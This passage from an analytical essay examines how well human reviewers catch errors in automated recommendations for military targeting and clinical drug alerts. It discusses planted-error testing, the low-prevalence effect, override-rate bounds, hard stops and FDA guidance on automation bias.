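Estimating one person's hit rate precisely takes many planted errors. Suppose a targeting cell plants 60 errors in an analyst's work and the analyst catches 3. The hit rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. A colleague who caught 8 of the 60, or 13%, might be no better at catching errors. With 600 planted errors and 30 caught, the interval would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%, but the analysts would spend much more of their time on invented cases.

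Planted errors measure only an analyst's hit rate, and an analyst who rejected everything would catch them all. The organisation therefore also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, either by planting outputs it knows to be right or by auditing the analyst's rejections.

Planted cases must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's images, who considered 34% of them unrealistic in some way. Some planted objects appeared to pass through other items, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws were much more common in images of loose items in trays (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

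The researchers think the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot. They still consider the system useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted images also tend to do well in a certification test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners in other tests, compared with 12% for the planted images at this airport. The tests and conditions may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on one kind of test.

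Planted cases could also help show whether automation bias has occurred. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove it. An organisation could instead give two groups of reviewers the same wrong answers, labelled as the software's recommendations for one group and unlabelled for the other. If the first group accepted more of them, the label would be the likely reason.

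### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to this.

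People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their criterion for reporting one becomes stricter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 is conventionally large), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

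Participants in these experiments searched images for objects, so applying the results to the approval of recommendations is an inference. The inference is plausible when an analyst has to spot a misidentified vehicle in a photograph. If it holds, this effect would add to the one described earlier, in which reviewers have less reason to check a machine that is rarely wrong.

The low-prevalence effect complicates planted tests, because planting errors makes errors more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that were rarely present, and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. In the last of four experiments, with 81 students, the hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4% when they added the extra trials. Planting errors can therefore improve performance during the test,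 so the measured hit rate probably overstates how well people would do without the planted errors.

The improvement was also larger for the letter that appeared in most of the planted trials, whose hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. If a targeting cell planted only misidentified vehicles, its analysts might get better at spotting those but not at noticing that the software had named the wrong person.

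Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people receive it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that no target was there. Becker and colleagues gave some students feedback only on planted cases, and those students did better overall, though planting cases helped even without feedback.

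People may also try harder when they suspect a test. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording people as they searched improved their overall detection. Reviewers may check more carefully while they think their employer is planting errors. If they can recognise the planted errors, they may catch those and still miss real ones.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients and weapons

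Unlike a fake bomb on an airport screen, a planted false target could get people killed if an analyst approved it and a commander ordered the strike. False targets therefore belong in training, or in live work only if the software blocks them from going past the analyst. The block would have to cover every route from the analyst's screen to a weapon, including copied lists and spoken messages. A hospital would need a similar block between a planted drug order and the pharmacy.

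Planting fake targets in live work has other risks. An analyst might dismiss a genuine target as a test, or approve a doubtful one believing that the block would catch it. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide has no time for a fake missile, so crews like that have to be tested in exercises instead. Exercises are safer, but everyone knows that nobody will die, and instructors usually include more threats than a crew would see in war.

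Exercises could also test the different role Santoro proposes for operators, which is to notice when a system as a whole is going wrong. Instructors could make the software misidentify more and more aircraft and record how long the crew takes to notice. Santoro considers this kind of monitoring more realistic than correcting single decisions under fire, but cites no evidence that people are good at it.

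All of this takes more work than confirming that a reviewer is trained and has a button for rejecting outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same choice under the European AI law in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources.

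### What a near-zero override rate implies

An override rate becomes informative when the machine's error rate is known. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so

hit rate ≤ override rate ÷ machine's error rate

If 10% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides 1% of all recommendations, the reviewer catches at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is correct. If the reported error rate for Lavender is right, about 3,700 names on its list were wrong. If officers had rejected 1% of the list, or 370 names, they would still have approved at least 3,330 of the wrong ones.

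The number of warnings a clinician accepts limits how many relevant ones they can have accepted. Clinicians in the New York study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. If 5.8% of those alerts had been relevant, as in the lower of the two Erlangen figures, the clinicians would have accepted at most about a sixth of the relevant ones. This is only an illustration, because the two places used different software and saw different patients, and a clinician can override an alert and still monitor the patient.

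The rule gives only the maximum share of errors a reviewer could have caught. Reviewer B overrides 5% of recommendations when 10% are wrong, so B could have caught half the errors but caught only 5% of them. A low override rate can also be appropriate. If 0.5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 0.5% might be catching all of them.

The error rate must also come from the same kind of work as the review being judged. A figure from exercises could be far too low for a war in which real missiles are rare, as the Patriot example suggests. To measure the error rate in live work, someone has to determine the correct decision for a sample of cases. Comparing those with the reviewer's decisions would give a direct estimate of the hit rate, which is more useful than an upper limit.

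A reviewer who overrides almost nothing may still recognise errors, but approve them because commanders have accepted a certain number of mistakes or because rejecting a target causes trouble. Estimates of d′ are unreliable in such cases, since z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Caruso and colleagues use the common fix of replacing a rate of zero with 1 ÷ (2 × the number of cases). On the invented list of 1,000 recommendations, that fix would give a reviewer who approved everything a d′ of about 0.7, only because the list contains more right recommendations than wrong ones. The raw counts, 0 of 100 errors caught and 0 of 900 good recommendations rejected, would be much harder to misread.

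## What would make review better in each field?

Hospitals have tried to make drug alerts more effective by showing fewer of them, grading them by severity and blocking the most dangerous orders. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though often with weak methods. Most proposals for better target review have not been tested, at least in public, so it is worth examining which medical results might also apply there.

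Alerts can improve prescribing even when clinicians dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing. Randomised trials reported a benefit less often than other studies did (8 of 13, compared with 50 of 56). Interaction alerts helped in only 5 of 10 studies, while alerts about unusual doses helped in 6 of 7.

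Eleven studies in the review measured patient outcomes (ten, according to the abstract), and seven found an improvement, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. The review counted favourable studies but didn't estimate the size of the benefit. Many of the studies also had flaws. For example, only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish results about alerts that failed. The evidence is a reason to keep alerts, but it shows little about how much they help.

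### Fewer and better-aimed warnings

One of the five favourable studies of interaction alerts was a Dutch trial in which nine intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only of high-risk combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that, among the trial's 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the number of high-risk combinations given by 12% to 14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations still given.

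This is better evidence than an acceptance rate because it concerns the drugs patients received. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial partly compared filtered alerts with no alerts.

Acceptance rates can make filtering look better than it is. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) describes a hospital where acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after it suppressed interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity. The review lists 19,217 alerts and 4,461 alerts for this study. If those are the totals before and after the change, over periods of similar length, accepted alerts fell from about 400 to about 170. The hospital may have suppressed some useful warnings along with the useless ones.

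Filters can also take into account the patient and the timing of each drug. Another hospital in the review changed the severity grades, the display, the tailoring of alerts and the period in which the software checked for interacting drugs. Prescribers became about four times as likely to accept an alert (risk ratio 4.02, 95% confidence interval 3.17 to 5.10). The hospital made these changes together, so it is unclear which ones helped. Adjusting the period would address the main fault at Leuven, where the software warned about blood thinners that patients never took together.

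Some alerts need to be repaired more than filtered. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all overrides.

The most common of these alerts prompted staff to check which medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. A panel of staff found that the alert appeared when doctors opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part of the check. Four of the eight alerts the panel reviewed existed because of regulations, which would make them harder to remove.

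An alert can also start to misfire without any change to the software. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about patients who were not in the right kind of isolation for their infection. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time.

Removing alerts may not save much time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or less than five seconds per alert. The larger benefit would come if clinicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

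Filtering could also work fairly well in targeting. Before suggesting a target, software could check how old the intelligence is and whether a protected site is nearby, and withhold any candidate that fails. A hospital filter that hides a correct warning lets a harmful drug order go ahead, whereas a targeting filter that hides a genuine target makes the force miss an opportunity. That can also lead to deaths, but it does not cause the force to strike the wrong person.

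Fixing faulty criteria should work for weapons as well as for drug alerts. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, and limiting them to the types Iraq was known to have might have kept the Tornado from matching. But Mayo could find its faulty alerts because staff overrode them so often. A targeting cell that approves nearly everything has few rejections to learn from, so it would have to audit its approvals to find faults.

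### Grading by severity

Grading alerts by severity lets a hospital demand more of the doctor when the danger is greater. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as "irrational", meaning they broke one of its rules on matters such as dose, quantity or purpose.

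| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The software would not issue a prescription flagged at the mandatory level unless the doctor revised it, so the 96.9% is close to what the rule guarantees and doesn't show that doctors judged these cases better. If a fifth of the mandatory flags had been mistaken, the software would have blocked those prescriptions too, and the figure would be the same.

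The 54.2% figure is more informative because doctors had a choice. Having to give a reason may have made them more willing to revise their prescriptions. But the levels also covered different problems, some easier to fix than others. Across all levels, doctors abandoned or changed 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged for treating a condition outside the drug's approved or recommended uses.

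A change to one rule shows how much the mix of flagged problems can affect the interception rate. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose limits for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between 2 and 4 a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors did not issue 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. The hospital's overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Much of that increase could have come from the thousands of added errors that were easy to correct, even if doctors responded to other flags as before.

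By December the rate had fallen to 32.7%, close to what the researchers predicted for a hospital that had never revised the rule. That prediction extends a rising trend from only three months of data, so it is weak evidence that the benefit disappeared.

Severity grades have had mixed effects elsewhere. Bittmann and colleagues cite a study of 50,788 interaction alerts in which the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts. But Leuven's prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, most of which were false alarms. Doctors probably won't act on a high grade unless it is accurate as well as rare.

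In targeting, a force could grade recommendations by how much harm a mistake would cause. A radar in open desert might need one reviewer, while an apartment building might need two reviewers and recent images. Reviewers could then spend more of their limited time on the riskiest targets, but they might assume that low-grade targets are safe to approve. Software using the outdated intelligence on Minab could have given the school a low grade because the school still appeared there as part of a military compound. Reviewers would therefore need to check some low-grade targets closely too.

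### Hard stops

A trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals found that a near-complete block can greatly change prescribing but also delay treatment that patients need. Strom and Schinnar's team published the trial in 2010, and the two summarise it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (2011). The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic involved in the UCSF overdose. Taking both makes serious bleeding much more likely.

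The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups. The control group kept the hospital's existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together. In the other group, the software refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the second route for only seven alerts.

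The study's desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients in the group with the block had problems with their treatment:

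- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not receive it to prevent infection.
- Two received warfarin late, by one day and three days.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early because of these cases. The board had originally doubted that it was ethical to withhold the block from the control group, because it was so sure the block would work.

The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said none of the four patients came to harm. But the block affected only 52 patients, so four delays is a high rate. Nobody knows how many serious bleeds it prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The main measure also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a necessary order, just as it did when a clinician sensibly dropped a dangerous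 one.

Hard stops could work for planned strikes on fixed targets, where an hour's delay often matters little. Software could block a target from reaching a commander until someone had confirmed the date of the latest image, or until a second reviewer had agreed. A target that is about to move is harder, because the force may lose it during the delay. As in Pennsylvania, the force would need a way to bypass the block in an emergency and a record of how often people used it.

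Lifting a block on a weapon should return the decision to a person without itself starting the attack. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had put the launchers on standby, but making one ready was enough to fire it.

### Safeguards for target review

The remedies in medicine are mostly meant to get clinicians to take good warnings seriously. People who review targets probably need to question recommendations they would otherwise accept, and several safeguards might help them do so.

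One improvement would be to have analysts make their own judgement before they see the software's. None of the target-identification experiments described earlier tested whether the order matters, so the argument for this is based mainly on reasoning. An analyst who has already studied the evidence can compare their own judgement with the software's. But if every case in the queue is there because the software flagged it, the analyst can guess the software's answer. To hide it, the targeting cell would need to mix in cases that the software had not flagged. This is practical for photographs of vehicles, but much less so for a list of 37,000 names.

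There is a stronger case for requiring evidence from a source the software did not use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and a second source confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If analysts approve only confirmed targets, they approve 810 right and 20 wrong. The error rate among approved targets falls from 10% to about 2.4%, but they also reject 90 genuine targets. If the second source only repeats the data the software used, it might confirm 90% of the wrong targets too, and the error rate among approved targets would stay at 10%.

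The second source also has to be working when the decision is made, and the Tornado's identification equipment was not. A rule could require positive evidence from the second source, so that a lack of response never counts as confirmation. This would be risky in air defence, because enemy missiles don't transmit identification signals and crews might fail to stop a real one. The rule is more reasonable for a planned strike, where analysts can wait for a new satellite image.

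Limiting the number of cases per reviewer would protect the time needed to check each one. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This assumes that decisions are made one after another, but many analysts can work at once and may have started days earlier. If each target needed 30 minutes of review, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. With a limit, commanders would have to find those people or strike fewer targets.

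Commanders would be under pressure to waive the limit in the first days of a war, when they want to strike the most targets. A limit on cases also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time well. Still, officials blamed the Minab strike partly on a lack of time to finalise targets, which a limit would address directly.

Requiring a reason for approval would make approving take more effort, but it might not improve review. Clinicians often enter meaningless reasons to get past a screen. In the Shanghai study, doctors recorded a reason for 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and the hospital issued 97% of them. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

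Specific questions would probably work better than a blank box or a menu. A form could require an analyst to enter the date of the latest image and the name of an independent source, which an auditor could check. If only approvals required these entries, some analysts would reject more targets to avoid the work, without getting better at recognising errors. Asking for a reason for either decision would reduce this problem but take more time.

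A second reviewer can also become a formality. At the Shanghai hospital, warning-level prescriptions went to a pharmacist if one was online and the doctor had given a reason. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription unless the doctor stopped or revised it. Pharmacists did not respond in time in 295 of the 1,384 cases sent to them, or 21%. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. Software for approving strikes should treat a reviewer's failure to respond as a refusal.

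Finally, software could interrupt a strike with a warning, for instance that intelligence is old or civilians are nearby. A War on the Rocks essay proposes going further and using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could warn, for example, that a lawful strike might anger an ally. The essay argues that this could work better than people reviewing unaided, but recognises that questioning the machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved.

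A red team that relied on the same outdated database as the targeting software would probably miss the same errors. It could also raise so many objections that staff stopped reading them. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, a government technology team, describes a similar problem with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. The machine often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators learned to press a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Software flaws led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

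Like drug alerts, strike warnings would therefore need accurate triggers, few interruptions and regular repair. Commanders could still dismiss them, as they reportedly did before Minab. A warning about a school or hospital might justify a hard stop that only someone outside the strike's chain of command could lift.

### When there are only seconds

Most of these safeguards take minutes or hours, which an air-defence crew may not have. A Patriot crew cannot request a satellite image or wait for a second reviewer while a ballistic missile approaches. If the crew had to apply these safeguards, the people the system protects could be killed.

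In the Modern War Institute essay discussed earlier, Michael Santoro proposes setting the balance between missed threats and wrongful attacks before a battle. Operators would then watch for system-wide failure, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than serve as the main protection against a single wrong decision.

Critics object that combat is too varied for rules set in advance. Santoro answers that if a situation is too unusual for a system trained on large amounts of data, a single stressed operator is unlikely to handle it better. This is persuasive if the operator has only the system's information, but a person can sometimes get more information elsewhere. For example, a better link to headquarters might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado.

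Limits set beforehand can also be wrong, as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were, and then every unit repeats the mistake. The Army's later rule that crews must use manual mode against aircraft is a better limit, because it restricts automation where misidentification is likely and still allows a quick response to ballistic missiles. Someone also has to revise limits when conditions change, as Mayo needed to do for its isolation alert when it ended universal masking.

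Watching for system-wide failure could sometimes work. In Iraq in 2003, the hypothetical missile classifier from the section on error rates would have produced about seven false missile labels a day, while real missile attacks came about once every three days. A headquarters that received the labels from every battery could notice the excess within a day or two, though a single battery would see only a few of them. This would not have helped an aircraft that a crew shot down on the first day, before a pattern emerged.

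Monitoring is also dull, and Dickerson argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing. Hawley faced the same problem with Patriot crews. Santoro expects technology to help operators notice when something is going wrong, but that technology would be another alarm, with its own false alarms and misses.

If operators no longer approve each shot, it may also be harder to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful one. Santoro proposes applying the military's distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to engineers, buyers and senior leaders as well as operators. An engineer who ignored a known fault would carry more blame than one who followed proper procedures. This could be fairer than reprimanding an officer who had seconds to decide, but it depends on investigators tracing the error to its source and on the military publishing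 or acting on what they find.

Santoro's argument is much weaker for planned strikes. An analyst with a day to examine a building has time to look for information the system lacks, unless commanders set too fast a pace. War on the Rocks adds that legal and political judgements are hard to settle in advance. Its example is an enemy commander who could lawfully be killed, but whose death would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks.

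### When clinical software recommends

Hospitals can also learn from weapon supervision. While clinical software mainly issues warnings, a high override rate attracts attention. When software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, accepting is the easiest response, so the override rate could fall because doctors have stopped examining the proposals. Managers used to worrying about overrides might mistake this for success.

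Suppose doctors override 20% of a program's antibiotic recommendations in its first year and 5% in its third. If the share of wrong recommendations has fallen from 15% to 3%, the drop in overrides could be entirely appropriate. If 15% are still wrong, doctors are now catching at most a third of the errors.

American regulators have considered this risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software. Broadly, exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decisions, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance the FDA issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the law.

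The FDA discusses automation bias under the requirement for independent review. In its slides for a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency defines the term much as this field usually does, including errors of omission. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information. The agency therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when deciding whether clinicians can review a recommendation.

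The slides give pairs of examples in which urgency makes the difference:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA intends to regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements |

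The boundary is still vague because, as the National Law Review points out, "time-critical" could describe much of healthcare. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the guidance's only cited source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

That is weak evidence for a rule, but the concern has better support from recent trials, in which wrong suggestions made clinicians less accurate. The effect of urgency is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make these mistakes more severe but not more frequent.

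In another respect, the new guidance is looser than the old. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said it imposed conditions that the law did not require, including that software offer more than one option. The FDA now accepts a single recommendation if only one option, such as a specific antibiotic, is clinically appropriate. Cooley describes such software as potentially exempt from the device definition. More precisely, according to the FDA slides, the software still fails one of the four criteria, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against it.

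This change could affect review because a doctor who sees a single antibiotic can approve it, as an analyst approves a target, instead of having to choose from a list. A list is not much of a safeguard if doctors always pick the first option, and adding poor alternatives to a correct recommendation would not help anyone. But hospitals should expect doctors to override a single recommendation less often, even if it is no more accurate.

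The agency recommends that software describe its method, data and test results in plain language, show relevant facts about the patient, and note what is unknown. It also warns against overloading the reader. These measures make review possible but don't establish whether doctors review the output. Cigna's medical directors were qualified to judge claims, yet they did not open the patients' files.

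A hospital could test how much its software influences doctors by borrowing a safeguard proposed for weapons targeting. For a random sample of patients, the software would show its recommendation only after the doctor had entered a treatment. If doctors' first choices differed from the software's in 25% of these cases, but they overrode only 3% of recommendations in ordinary use, the gap would suggest that the software was changing many of their decisions. Experts could then review the disagreements to see whether the doctor or the software had been right.
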